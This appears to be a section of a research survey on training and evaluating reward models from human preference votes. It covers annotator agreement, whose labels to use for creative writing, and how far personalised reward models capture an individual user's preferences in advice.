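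These figures apply to training. The percentages in the table come from tests against all 100 judgements per item, more than any large preference dataset discussed here has. When Kohli compared small samples directly with the full votes, disagreement among three annotators correlated at only 0.44 with disagreement among all 100. The correlation was 0.74 for ten annotators and 0.85 for twenty. A benchmark with three votes per pair is therefore a poor guide to which pairs are contested.

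A few votes per pair can still show which of two models predicts vote shares better. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* proves that sampling adds the same amount to every model's expected Brier score. With three annotators on each of the two example pairs, a perfect model would average 0.055 instead of zero. X would average 0.1175 and Y 0.0675, still 0.05 apart. A developer comparing models can collect a few votes on each of many pairs, but one who wants to label particular pairs as divisive should collect many votes on each.

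### What a vote share means on the error view

Someone who believes in one correct ranking can still train on vote shares. *RewardUQ* (2026) describes the usual reading of the Bradley-Terry model, in which each response has a fixed reward and all the randomness lies in the labels. A 60:40 vote for response A then suggests that A is slightly better, and a 95:5 vote suggests that it is much better. Rounding both to "A wins" loses information about the size of the difference.

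Votes can also be used to estimate the probability that one response is better, but this probability can differ from the vote share. Suppose each annotator independently picks the better response 60 per cent of the time. If three of five choose A, the chance that A is better is 60 per cent, the same as the vote share. If 60 of 100 choose A, the chance is above 99.9 per cent. In the second case, a developer who wants to know which response is correct should train towards near-certainty, while one who wants to predict what people will choose should keep the target at 60 per cent, however many votes come in.

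### What matching the votes leaves out

A proper scoring rule rewards a model for predicting the votes, including the mistakes in them. In the earlier example, where slips turned a 67:33 division into a 60:40 vote, a model that predicts 67 per cent scores worse than one that predicts 60 per cent. Gordon and colleagues' formula can correct the shares for slips before scoring, but it cannot correct them for a shared habit, such as choosing the longer response, so a model can still lower its Brier score by learning that habit.

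The annotators may also differ from the users. Suppose 70 per cent of people under 40 prefer A, but only 40 per cent of older people do. If four-fifths of the annotators are under 40, 64 per cent of the votes will go to A. If only half the users are under 40, 55 per cent of users prefer A. A reward model that predicts 64 per cent is accurate for the annotators but nine points too high for the users. The developer can reweight the votes, but only with a record of the annotators' ages and some reason to think that age is the relevant difference.

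A reward model can predict the right population's vote shares perfectly without showing who disagrees. Suppose ten pairs each divide people 60:40, and a developer always follows the majority. If the same 40 per cent are in the minority every time, they never get the response they prefer. If the minority is a different random group each time, people get their preferred response on about six of the ten pairs on average, and nearly everybody gets it on some. The vote shares are identical, so a model that predicts them perfectly has a Brier score of zero in both cases.

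Vote shares on pairs can also fail to show which response people like best. Suppose half the population ranks three responses A, B, C, and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every pair splits 50:50, and B is nobody's favourite. If people were instead spread evenly over all six orders, every pair would still split 50:50, but B would be the favourite of a third of them. Thies and colleagues prove more generally that a model can be calibrated on every pair and still be wrong about full rankings. To distinguish the two populations, a developer would have to ask people to rank all three responses or name their favourite, or record how each person voted across pairs.

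## Shared standards and personal taste in creative writing

Vote shares give equal weight to every annotator's judgement. In *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), the philosopher David Hume argued that some readers' judgements of literature should count for more. He retold a story from *Don Quixote* in which two men taste wine from a cask. One praises it apart from a hint of leather, the other apart from a hint of iron. The onlookers laugh at both until someone empties the cask and finds a key on a leather strap. Hume thought that some readers similarly notice qualities in literature that others miss. He defined the standard of taste as the joint verdict of unprejudiced critics who had long practice and had compared many works.

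If Hume is right, a developer should ask practised critics and treat their shared verdict as close to a correct answer. There is some evidence that such verdicts exist. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1982 study by the psychologist Teresa Amabile in which expert writers largely agreed when they ranked poetry and prose. It also notes that American creative writing programmes assign very similar reading lists, although people who have studied the same books may have learned to like the same things.

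Hume himself allowed for personal taste. He thought a reader might love Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and that no argument could show which preference was right.

The case for taste is stronger when experts answer specific questions about a story. *Can Artificial Intelligence Write Like Borges?* (2025) reports intraclass correlations for literary experts' answers about Spanish microfiction. This measure has a maximum of 1 and is higher when ratings depend more on the text and less on the rater. It was 0.87 on one question but only 0.16 to 0.29 on three others. The experts also agreed more about two stories by an expert author than about those by an emerging writer.

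Experts can agree more closely about which stories are better overall. *Art or Artifice?* (2023) asked eight writers and teachers of writing how they would measure creativity, and condensed their 126 suggestions into 14 yes-or-no tests, such as whether the ending feels earned and whether the story avoids clichés. Experts then applied the tests to 48 stories, 12 from *The New Yorker* and 36 by AI models, with three experts for each story. *The Reader is the Metric* (Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno, 2025) counted how many tests each expert thought a story had passed, and found that the experts favoured AI stories only 2 per cent of the time. This was an easy comparison, because it set *New Yorker* fiction against models from 2023. Experts can share a standard that separates very good stories from weak ones and still disagree about two stories of similar quality, which is the comparison a reward model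 usually has to make.

### What agreement figures can show

Low agreement doesn't mean that readers have nothing in common. Five annotators rated short Persian literary texts for *CLIN* (2026), which also reports intraclass correlations. For the average of the five ratings, the figure was 0.40 for originality, 0.49 for overall creativity and 0.56 for elaboration. A standard formula links the reliability R of an average of k ratings to the reliability r of a single one:

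R = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With k = 5 and R = 0.49, r is only 0.16. The annotators shared some sense of what was creative, but any one rating reflected little of it. By the same formula, reaching a reliability of 0.8 would require averaging ratings from about 21 annotators. That average would estimate their shared judgment well but hide any differences in personal taste.

An annotator's rate of agreement with the majority can overstate how far annotators share a standard, because the annotator's own vote counts towards the majority. In *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (2026), three annotators judged the coherence, realism and plot completion of 50 AI-written texts. Their average kappa was about 0.22, but each matched the majority 75 to 87 per cent of the time, which the paper interprets as a sign of a coherent joint verdict. However, three people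 voting by coin toss would also each match the majority 75 per cent of the time, because a person is outvoted only when the other two both vote the other way.

*Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025) reports a much higher kappa, 0.78, for whether an expression in a text seems novel. It uses a version of kappa that fixes chance agreement at one half, because ordinary kappa is unreliable when one answer dominates. But annotators called only 7 per cent of expressions novel. Two people who each marked 7 per cent at random would agree on 87 per cent of expressions and score 0.74 on this version of kappa.

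*Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* (2026) treats disagreement among judges as a structural property of creative evaluation rather than noise, but low agreement alone can't support that conclusion.

### A benchmark of trained judgement

WritingPreferenceBench tests whether reward models can recognise good writing when neither response contains an obvious mistake. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) describes how ByteDance and the research community M-A-P built it. Twenty language models wrote responses to prompts in 51 categories, and an automatic filter removed about 15 per cent of the responses for errors or for ignoring the prompt. Annotators scored the rest from 0 to 3, where 3 means creative and fit to publish, 2 competent but predictable, and 1 formulaic. The result is 1,800 preference pairs, 1,200 in English and 600 in Chinese. They include poems and fiction as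 well as meeting minutes and product manuals.

The 11 annotators spent eight hours in training, where they learned the scoring rubric, practised on 50 examples with agreed answers, and discussed their disagreements as a group. The team kept a pair only if at least two of three annotators preferred the same response, the scores were at least one point apart, and nothing else, such as a large difference in length, seemed to explain the choice.

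These rules remove most of the pairs that divided the annotators. If the gap means the difference between average scores, the rules would exclude a pair when two annotators put A one point ahead and the third put B one point ahead, because the average gap is only a third of a point. A split pair can survive if the majority feels more strongly than the dissenter, but the benchmark then records only the winner. It therefore tests whether a reward model has learned a standard that these annotators share, partly because they were taught it, but can't test whether the model recognises that readers want different things. For English, the standard is also narrow, because four people did all the scoring.

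Taste only partly explains the differences within the pairs. A response could score 1 for being in the wrong language or for awkward wording, and the typical losing response in Chinese scored 1 while the winner scored 3. The lengths of the winning English responses varied three times as much as those of the losing ones, which could not happen if the two responses in each pair were closely matched.

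The table shows the accuracy of the seven reward models. Four give each response a single score, as in the standard method. The other three generate written reasoning before choosing a response.

| Reward model | Method | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath-7B | Single score | 46.8% | 53.5% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Single score | 62.6% | 55.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | Single score | 53.1% | 52.0% |
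| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | Single score | 46.8% | 51.2% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | Reasoning first | 56.8% | 50.3% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | Reasoning first | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | Reasoning first | 81.8% | 73.3% |

The four single-score models averaged 52.7 per cent, which the paper calls indistinguishable from guessing. That description does not fit RM-Mistral-7B, which scored more than three points above 50 per cent, because random guessing on 1,200 pairs would almost always land within three points. AceMath, one of the other three models, was built to judge mathematics.

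One row in the detailed English results may also be a copying error. The results for AceMath-7B and Skywork-Gemma-2-27B are identical in seven of the eight genres and differ by one point in the eighth, which is very unlikely for two models from different developers. Without both models' English results, the single-score average is 54.7 per cent.

*Beyond Correctness* emphasises how widely accuracy varies between genres. On Chinese poetry, for instance, Skywork-Gemma-2-27B scored 81.8 per cent and AceMath scored 18.2 per cent, but these scores represent 9 and 2 correct answers out of 11. A model that guessed would get at least 9 or at most 2 right on about one in 15 sets of 11 pairs, and the results table has many sets this small.

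The paper also suggests that a reward model may need to reason before it can judge writing, but only one model's results support this. Another model of the same size that also reasons first, RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B, scored 25 points lower in English. Language models acting as judges averaged 53.9 per cent, and those that reasoned at length did no better than the rest. OpenAI's o3, for example, scored 48.1 per cent in English.

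Somewhat newer judges did only a little better. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) showed judges 526 pairs from the benchmark, each in both orders. GPT-5.2 matched 53 per cent of the labels, or 57 per cent with a written rubric, and the open model Qwen3-32B matched 64 per cent when it reasoned first. Neither model is among the strongest of late 2026, so current judges may do better.

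### Learning from Reddit votes

LitBench uses stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where members answer a prompt with a short story and readers upvote the ones they like. Fein and colleagues paired stories written for the same prompt and treated the one with more upvotes as the winner. The two upvote counts had to differ by at least 25 per cent. The winner also had to be the later post, so that it couldn't have won just by being visible for longer. Finally, the team balanced the pairs so that the longer story won about half the time. That left 43,827 pairs for training and 2,480 for testing.

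An ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model with 8 billion parameters, trained on these pairs, chose the more popular story 78 per cent of the time. The best judge not trained on them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did so 73 per cent of the time. A model trained to choose without giving an explanation also reached 78 per cent, but one trained to reason before choosing reached only 72 per cent.

This is the opposite of the pattern in WritingPreferenceBench, where the best model reasoned first and models that gave only a single score did badly. A single score can evidently capture much of what a group of readers likes if the model was trained on that group's choices. The reward models' poor results on WritingPreferenceBench are probably due more to their training data than to how they produce a score.

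The LitBench models learned the taste of a particular group of readers. In the 50 pairs that the researchers read, the winning stories often had a twist, a clever punchline or surprising humour. Reddit's users are disproportionately male, educated and middle-aged, according to reports that Fein and colleagues cite, and people upvote for social reasons as well as literary ones. The upvote totals also don't show how divided readers were. A story with 400 upvotes may have pleased nearly all its readers, or delighted one group and bored the others.

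Fein and colleagues checked whether this taste extends to other readers. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the reward model picked the best and worst for each prompt. Between 10 and 13 crowdworkers then compared each pair. They chose the story the model had picked as best 57 per cent of the time and the one it had picked as worst 41 per cent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's choices did no better than chance, so the trained model had learned something that carries over to other readers. Still, the best and worst of 64 stories should be easy to tell apart, so either the AI stories were all much alike or these readers wanted something different from Reddit's.

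### Two profiles of reader

Marco and colleagues tried to measure such differences reader by reader. They combined five datasets that together cover 1,471 stories and 101 readers, from business students to professional critics. They described each story by 17 measurable features, such as sentence length, range of vocabulary, variety of topics and how much the mood changes. For each reader, they trained a small model to predict which of two stories the reader had rated higher, and recorded which features the model relied on most.

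The method had no information about the readers' backgrounds, but it separated them into a group of mostly lay readers and a group of mostly experts. Sentence structure, vocabulary and ease of reading were important to the first group, while variety of topics, sentence rhythm and changes in mood were important to the second. Literature students were spread across both groups.

Marco and colleagues conclude that a universal standard of good writing may be an oversimplification. Their data can't fully support this, because the experts and the lay readers judged different stories. The experts compared GPT-4 with the novelist Patricio Pron, or older models with *The New Yorker*, while the lay readers, who were business students, compared a small language model with average writers. A feature can only predict a reader's ratings if it varies among the stories that reader saw. If the human and AI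 stories in one dataset differ mainly in mood, mood will look important to everyone who rated them. Part of the apparent difference between the experts' and lay readers' preferences may therefore come from the stories they read.

### Experts and lay readers on the same excerpts

A fairer comparison gives both groups the same texts. Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, recruited 28 writers, nearly all from leading American creative writing programmes, and had them imitate 50 well-known authors in excerpts of up to 450 words. AI models did the same task in two ways. First, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions as the writers, along with 20 sample passages by the author. Second, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, training it further on an author's complete works.

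Three of the writers and five lay readers then judged each pair of excerpts, one human and one AI, without knowing which was which. No writer judged their own work. The table shows how often the majority of each group thought the human excerpt was better written.

| How the AI excerpt was made | Pairs | Experts chose the human | Lay readers chose the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and samples | 150 | 82.7% | 44.0% |
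| Fine-tuning on the author's books | 90 | 37.8% | 31.1% |

Experts strongly preferred human writing until the researchers fine-tuned the AI, and then preferred the AI writing in 62 per cent of pairs. According to the abstract, lay readers consistently preferred AI writing, but they chose the human writing in 44 per cent of 150 pairs, which is close enough to half to be chance. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), a related study, found a clearer lean towards AI among 516 general readers. Before fine-tuning, they chose the AI excerpt as better written in 50 to 62 per cent of trials, depending on the model.

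The experts also agreed with one another more than the general readers did. After fine-tuning, Chakrabarty and colleagues report kappas for writing quality of 0.67 for the experts and 0.12 for the general readers. They estimate that the average expert chose the AI excerpt 58 per cent of the time and the average general reader 70 per cent. These figures imply that two experts would make the same choice on about 84 per cent of pairs, and two general readers on about 63 per cent. Two general readers would agree on 58 per cent of pairs even if each chose at random, picking the AI excerpt 70 per cent of the time.

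A near-even overall result can therefore hide a strong consensus. The experts mostly agreed about each pair, favouring the AI in some and the human in others. The general readers leaned towards the AI but rarely agreed about which pairs were exceptions. Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute this to diverse tastes and call it a distinct pattern of preference rather than noise. The general readers' lean is real, but their low agreement could equally come from people who barely cared which excerpt they chose.

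The reasons readers gave help explain the gap. Of one pair of excerpts, an expert praised the first for its idiosyncratic voice and internet slang. A lay reader found it conversational and hard to follow, had to reread parts, and preferred the second for its simple language. Both noticed the voice but valued it differently, so this looks like a difference in taste.

Another lay reader complained about "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who was known for long sentences. Hume might say that the reader had missed something, as the onlookers missed the leather in the wine, but a reader who knew the sentences were deliberately long could still dislike them.

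Experts sometimes gave the same reason independently. Two faulted an imitation of Annie Ernaux for explaining too much, and two singled out the same image of a blue pot in an imitation of Cheryl Strayed. Hume's theory predicts such agreement, but people with similar training would also be expected to agree, and the experts all lived in the United States and were aged 25 to 35. According to the critic Mark McGurl, whom Chakrabarty and Dhillon cite, the main advice in creative writing programmes changed from "show, don't tell" in the 1940s and 1950s to "find your voice" in the 1960s and 1970s. A panel of graduates from an earlier decade might have agreed just as closely on different winners.

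The experts also had limited confidence in their own criteria. Weeks later, Chakrabarty and Dhillon told 21 of them which of their favourites were written by AI. One worried that they had looked mainly for readability and so had chosen the easier piece over the more original one. Learning who wrote the pieces may have prompted this doubt, so it isn't a retest of the original judgement. A reward model is given only the text, so it can't learn a preference that depends on knowing who wrote it.

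### Judgement that nobody has written down

If a group of readers shares a standard, a developer might hope to write it down as a rubric and have a language model apply it. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (October 2026) tested how much of a shared preference such criteria can capture. Their dataset, CreativePreferences, has 2.8 million texts in seven fields, from fiction and jokes to mathematics and computer code. They used decisions people had already made, such as upvotes, prizes and editors' acceptances, instead of asking annotators to compare texts.

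For each kind of decision, they compared two predictors:

1. The researchers gathered criteria that might explain people's choices. They took some from existing rubrics, professional guidance and community rules, and had language models propose others from examples. For stories, one criterion was that the prose has no stumbles when read aloud.
2. Programs and language models scored every text on each criterion, and the researchers trained a predictor on those scores.
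3. They trained a second predictor, the full model, which could also read the text itself.
4. They tested both on texts that neither had seen, using AUROC, on which 0.5 is no better than guessing.

For upvotes on r/WritingPrompts, the criteria reached an AUROC of 0.665 and the full model 0.792. Guessing would score 0.5, so the criteria captured (0.665 − 0.5)/(0.792 − 0.5), or 57 per cent, of the full model's improvement over guessing. More criteria would not have helped much. Going from 8 to 144 raised the AUROC from 0.607 to 0.665, and the researchers estimate that it would level off at 0.668.

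The remaining 43 per cent must reflect something that recurs across many readers' choices, because a model can't predict random votes on stories it has never seen. That could be an irrelevant cue, such as a popular genre, so the researchers looked for such cues and corrected for them. They estimated the part beyond the written criteria at 34 to 43 per cent.

In one example, a prompt about a necromancer, the criteria-based predictor ranked a scene between a master and an apprentice first out of 22 stories. Half of the scene was dialogue, and it scored full marks for rising tension and payoff. The full model's top-ranked story was a first-person account with no dialogue, which scored zero for rising tension and payoff but full marks for voice. Each predictor ranked the other's top story about tenth. In tests on stories by people, when the two predictors picked different stories for a prompt,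 the readers' favourite was the full model's pick 1.5 times as often as the criteria-based predictor's.

This is evidence against treating everything outside a rubric as error, but it doesn't show how much taste is personal. The researchers' equation combines noise and personal preference in a single term, and separating them would require each reader's votes, which the team had only for academic peer review. Taste that counts as "shared" here may also belong only to a majority. If 60 per cent of a forum's members love twist endings and the rest dislike them, a model can predict the vote totals well by learning the taste of the 60 per cent.

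The written criteria did much better at predicting editors' choices. For best-of lists of stories, the full model had no advantage over the criteria. Across the fields, the gap between the model and the criteria tended to be wider where more people took part in each decision. Editors may apply standards that are easier to put into words. However, the researchers didn't ask experts to write rubrics for these particular decisions, and such rubrics might also narrow the gap for crowd votes.

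The annotators for WritingPreferenceBench, by contrast, learned a rubric before scoring. Their labels probably reflect more of the preferences people can state and less of the unstated preferences that Spangher and colleagues found in votes from ordinary readers. A reward model that does well on that benchmark could still miss much of what makes a story popular.

### Choosing whose labels to use

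Suppose a developer has a reward model that always scores human writing above AI writing. On the 150 pairs that Chakrabarty and Dhillon collected before fine-tuning, it would be 82.7 per cent accurate against the experts' majority labels and 44.0 per cent accurate against the lay readers'. The developer could publish either figure as the model's accuracy at judging writing, but neither means much without a description of the judges.

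Experts are the obvious annotators for a tool that helps a literary magazine sort submissions. The developer of an assistant that writes bedtime stories should instead ask the people who will read the stories, because a parent who prefers plain prose isn't making a mistake that a novelist should correct.

Even then, there is a good reason to consult experts. Their labels might predict what regular users will think in six months better than those users' first impressions do. Whether a phrase is a cliché depends on how often the reader has met it, and somebody who uses an AI model every day will read far more of its prose than a study participant who sees a few excerpts. Before fine-tuning, experts were less likely to choose an excerpt the more it sounded like AI, and clichés and similar habits of style explained about 16 per cent of this effect. General readers showed no such aversion, but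 regular users may come to find the same habits tiresome. None of these studies followed readers for long enough to test whether their preferences change in this way.

The number of votes needed per pair also depends on who is judging. Experts from similar backgrounds agree so often that three votes give a fair idea of their shared view, though not of other people's. General readers' votes depend so weakly on which excerpts they saw that five votes per pair provide little evidence of which excerpt they prefer as a group. A developer who wants to know that collective preference needs many more votes per pair, and even then the readers' disagreement limits accuracy. To serve each reader individually, the developer needs that reader's past choices.

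A better test set would have experts and ordinary readers judge the same pairs, and would record who cast each vote. The developer could then report a reward model's accuracy separately for each group. Having the same people judge some of the pairs again would help show how much of the low agreement among ordinary readers comes from lasting taste.

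## Personal advice and the preferences of the person who asked

An annotator who judges advice usually has to guess what would suit somebody else, whereas anyone who reads a story can say how much they enjoyed it. Suppose two people ask a chatbot, "Should I quit my job before I've found another?" One has a year's savings and a manager who shouts at her. The other supports two children and would lose his work visa if he quit. A reply that encourages quitting might be right for her but disastrous for him. If annotators see only the question, their choice between that reply and a more cautious one will depend on the situation they imagine, or on what they would do themselves.

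If both users described their circumstances, much of the disagreement would disappear. Some would remain, because two people with the same savings and visa can still differ over how much risk to take. Either way, the developer needs information about the user that more votes from strangers won't provide.

### How far other people agree about advice

Strangers agree very little about which advice is better. Zhao, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Council*, had 20 language models expand short scenarios into 100 first-person dilemmas. In one scenario, a woman learns that her younger brother's schoolmates are bullying him, but he begs her not to tell their parents. Then 102 people compared AI responses to the dilemmas, with about 11 judging each comparison and no ties allowed. Two raters favoured the same response 51.9 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent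 expected by chance.

The votes still contained some information. If every pair split people 60:40, two randomly chosen raters would agree 0.6² + 0.4² = 52 per cent of the time, almost exactly the observed rate. Weak leanings of that size can add up over many pairs. The ranking of nine AI models by human votes correlated at 0.92 with the ranking that the 20 language models produced by judging one another.

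Carelessness probably doesn't explain all of the disagreement. Zhao and colleagues showed each person two of the dilemmas twice and dropped anyone who reversed a strong preference. But two repeats are a weak test, and many raters may hardly have cared which response they chose. In one sample dilemma, a user has insulted her best friend's boyfriend and wants to regain the friend's trust. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o both tell her to give the friend space, reflect on her jealousy and be patient, and the responses differ mainly in that one is written in paragraphs and the other as a numbered list.

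Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that these judgements were not first-hand, and that an outsider may find a real conflict hard to evaluate. Language models wrote the dilemmas, so there was also nobody who could say which response would have helped.

Raters agree much more when they apply a detailed standard. In *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), two raters scored 4,134 pieces of AI advice with a rubric that, among other things, capped one score if the advice ignored the user's constraints. They gave identical scores 81 to 88 per cent of the time, depending on the criterion (weighted kappas from 0.76 to 0.91). Two people who scored AI counselling for *PsychAgent* (2026) gave identical scores 74.2 per cent of the time (weighted kappa 0.675). These figures aren't directly comparable with the 51.9 per cent, because scoring one response is a different task from choosing between two. They suggest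 that people can agree on whether advice meets a standard, though that standard may differ from the user's own.

### Answers written for one user

A developer could instead test a reward model against the asker's own criteria. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) does this with 2,830 questions about arts, lifestyle and society. The questions come from an earlier dataset that lists about five things each user wanted the answer to address. Each item has a question, a profile of the user's earlier posts, and two answers. Gemini-3-Flash wrote both answers, one to meet the user's criteria and the other to avoid them. In one item, a user has a problem at work, and the criteria include communication with the supervisor. The answer written to meet the criteria encourages a planned conversation, while the other discusses technical matters.

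Gemini-3-Flash achieved the highest accuracy, 75.94 per cent, on the lifestyle questions. It scored 72.36 per cent on arts, and most other general models scored between 60 and 75 per cent. Ma and colleagues conclude that current reward models struggle with personal preferences.

However, Ma and colleagues withheld the user's profile from the models in this test, because most reward models have not been trained to use such information and adding it made them less accurate. Without it, a model can only pick the answer that seems better in general, so the score measures how often that answer was also the one written for the user.

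This strategy works better than it should because of how the team built the pairs. Human annotators scored every answer out of 5, and the table gives the range of average scores across the three subject areas.

| Quality | Answers written to meet the criteria | Answers written to miss them |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 4.94–4.99 | 4.55–4.72 |
| Relevance | 4.97–4.99 | 4.50–4.63 |
| General helpfulness | 4.89–4.97 | 4.30–4.55 |
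| The user's own criteria | 4.84–4.93 | 1.44–1.49 |

Ma and colleagues say the two kinds of answer differ only in how well they suit the user. But the rejected answers also scored 0.4 to 0.7 points lower on general helpfulness, so a reward model could often choose correctly without accounting for the user's preferences.

Style may help a little too. A simple classifier given only how often each answer used common words such as "the" and "of" could tell the two kinds apart 61 to 65 per cent of the time. But rewording all the answers changed the accuracy of six reward models by no more than about two points, so those models were probably not relying on style.

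The criteria for the labels come from needs that users had described, but no user compared the two answers. A user might list five things they want to know and then prefer a reply that covers two of them well.

The benchmark also leaves out cases where two users ask the same question but need opposite answers, which is what makes advice difficult. If the benchmark included each pair of answers twice, once for each user, a reward model that ignored the user would score exactly 50 per cent, because it would rank the answers the same way both times.

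Reward models designed for personalisation did worse than most of the general ones. Four such designs, built on an 8-billion-parameter model, scored between 49 and 68 per cent. This is weak evidence against personalisation, because they normally learn from a user's earlier choices and the benchmark has only one question per user. The team had to adapt them, train them on other data and, in the main comparison, test them without profiles. Adding profiles improved accuracy in 12 of 15 comparisons. However, on a 3-billion-parameter model, an ordinary Bradley-Terry model with no profile beat all four designs.

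Ma and colleagues also report that their benchmark predicts how useful a reward model will be in practice. They used six reward models to pick the best of 16 responses and to train a small language model, and a judge then scored the results against the users' criteria. The rank correlations with benchmark accuracy were 0.26 and 0.37. These were higher than the correlations for two rival benchmarks, but with only six models they could easily be due to chance. The reward model with the lowest accuracy came second in both tests.

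### Votes from the people who asked

Some datasets do record which answer the user preferred. Jia, Song and colleagues (2025), in *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling*, collected 10,794 comparisons from LMArena, where people vote on answers to their own questions. They kept creative and everyday questions that did not require technical accuracy. Creative writing was the largest group, at 18 per cent, so the results aren't only about advice. The table compares seven reward models' accuracy in predicting these votes with their accuracy on RewardBench 2, where most questions have checkable answers.

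| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | Users' votes on subjective questions |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 84.1% | 68.7% |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 8B | 78.4% | 66.9% |
| Skywork-V2, Llama 3.2 3B | 74.7% | 66.9% |
| Skywork v0.2, Llama 3.1 8B | 71.8% | 62.1% |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT, RewardBench 2 version | 68.2% | 60.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B base, RewardBench 2 version | 64.9% | 61.0% |
| Tulu 3 8B, earlier version | 59.0% | 62.3% |

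The models' scores span 25 points on RewardBench 2 but fewer than nine on the users' votes. The same three models lead on both, so the benchmark still gives some information about subjective questions. Among the other four, models with higher benchmark scores did not match the votes better.

Two annotators read 50 of the cases and found both responses acceptable in more than 92 per cent of them. Users could declare a tie, yet they picked a winner in 78.8 per cent of all comparisons. Many users evidently preferred one answer even when an outsider would have accepted both. Jia and colleagues didn't ask anyone to vote again, so some of these preferences may have been momentary.

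Jia and colleagues also had GPT-4o suggest reasons for preferring each response, then sorted the reasons automatically into two groups. The groups did not correspond to which response had won, and they conclude that people have no unified preference on subjective questions. The test is too crude to establish that, because automatic sorting separates texts by their most prominent difference, which might be content versus style, and could easily miss a preference that most users share.

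The suggested reasons were more useful for testing whether a reward model can follow a stated preference. Each pair of responses appeared twice, once with reasons favouring each response. A 4-billion-parameter reward model trained to take the reasons as input chose the response they favoured 97.27 per cent of the time, compared with 91.96 per cent for GPT-4.1. Jia and colleagues then used their reward models to rank language models for users who like long answers and for users who like short ones. The two rankings were nearly opposite, with a correlation of −0.83.

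The matching was easy because GPT-4o had been given both responses when it wrote each set of reasons. Similarly, Gemini-3-Flash scored 98 to 99 per cent on Personalized RewardBench when it was given the user's criteria. Models can apply a clearly stated preference, so the harder problem for developers is finding out what users want when they haven't said.

### Giving the evaluator personal information

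A reward model that is given facts about a user may still fail to predict which answer the user wants. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 87 people compared pairs of answers to their own questions, where one answer was written using personal facts about them and the other was not. The table shows how often different evaluators agreed with the participants on the 291 pairs where the participant had called one answer "much better".

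| Evaluator | Matched the user |
|---|---|
| Always choose the answer without personal facts | 55.0% |
| Skywork-V2 reward model, without the user's facts | 58.8% |
| Skywork-V2 reward model, with the user's facts | 52.9% |
| GPT-5.2 as a judge, with the user's facts | 58.1% |
| Model fitted to users' judgements | 72.8% |

With so few pairs, each figure has a margin of error of five or six points. The first four results are therefore hard to tell apart, but the last is clearly higher.

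When the Skywork model had the personal facts, it scored the answer that used them higher in 81.1 per cent of pairs, but participants preferred that answer in only 45.0 per cent. They especially disliked heavy personalisation. When the researchers told the answering model to use personal facts wherever it could, participants preferred its answer 34.6 per cent of the time and the plain one 49.3 per cent.

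To build the fitted model, the researchers had a language model read pairs along with the participants' choices and propose features that might explain those choices, such as length or unjustified assumptions about the user. They scored each pair on about a dozen features and used logistic regression to estimate how much each one mattered. The two largest weights were for more headings and greater length, followed by whether the personal facts were relevant to the question and whether the evidence justified the assumptions.

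These weights are the same for everybody, and the researchers tested the model on people whose judgements were not in its training data, so its advantage comes from tastes that many users share. Features unrelated to personal facts, such as length and layout, were enough for 67.0 per cent accuracy. A label from the person who asked may therefore reflect common tastes as much as that person's own.

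The paper describes 72.8 per cent accuracy as approaching the 73.9 per cent rate at which people repeated a strong preference in its three-day retest, but a model could exceed that rate. The retest rate implies that about 15 per cent of labels differ from the person's settled choice, so a model that knew everyone's settled choices would match about 85 per cent of labels. Individual preferences could account for some of the gap between 72.8 and 85 per cent.

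### Learning one person's preferences

To score a reward model against an individual, a developer needs several choices by the same person, some to learn from and others to test on. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, use a set of scoring functions that all users share, and give each user a different set of weights:

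score for user u = w₁ × f₁ + w₂ × f₂ + … + w_K × f_K

Each f scores a response on a different quality, such as brevity or warmth, and the user's weights add up to 1. Two users can therefore rank the same replies in opposite orders, like the two annotators who weighed thoroughness and brevity differently. The method estimates the weights from a user's past choices, along with how uncertain those estimates are when the choices are few or inconsistent.

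| Source of the choices | One reward model for everyone | Best personalised model |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated users with very diverse preferences | 90.4% | 95.3% |
| People comparing summaries | 60.9% | 62.9% |
| People rating conversations (PRISM) | 60.1% | 61.8% |

Personalisation helped with simulated users but added only about two points with real ones. One reason could be a lack of data, since PRISM users had fewer than six conversations each on average. A user who prefers the blunter of two replies 70 per cent of the time has a 42 per cent chance of picking it at least five times in six choices, compared with 11 per cent for a user with no preference. Six choices are therefore too few to tell these users apart reliably.

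Lack of data can't be the whole explanation, though. In the summary experiment, the reward model had 150 comparisons from each person in the training group, yet its accuracy for them rose only from 61.5 to 63.3 per cent. They may have had similar tastes in summaries, or their choices may have been too inconsistent to predict. People may differ more over advice than over summaries, but this experiment did not test that.

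### Advice that pleases and advice that helps

A reward model that predicted every user's choices perfectly could still favor bad advice. Someone who has just argued with her sister may sincerely prefer a reply that says she was right, even if apologizing would serve her better. She hasn't misread anything, and she might make the same choice tomorrow.

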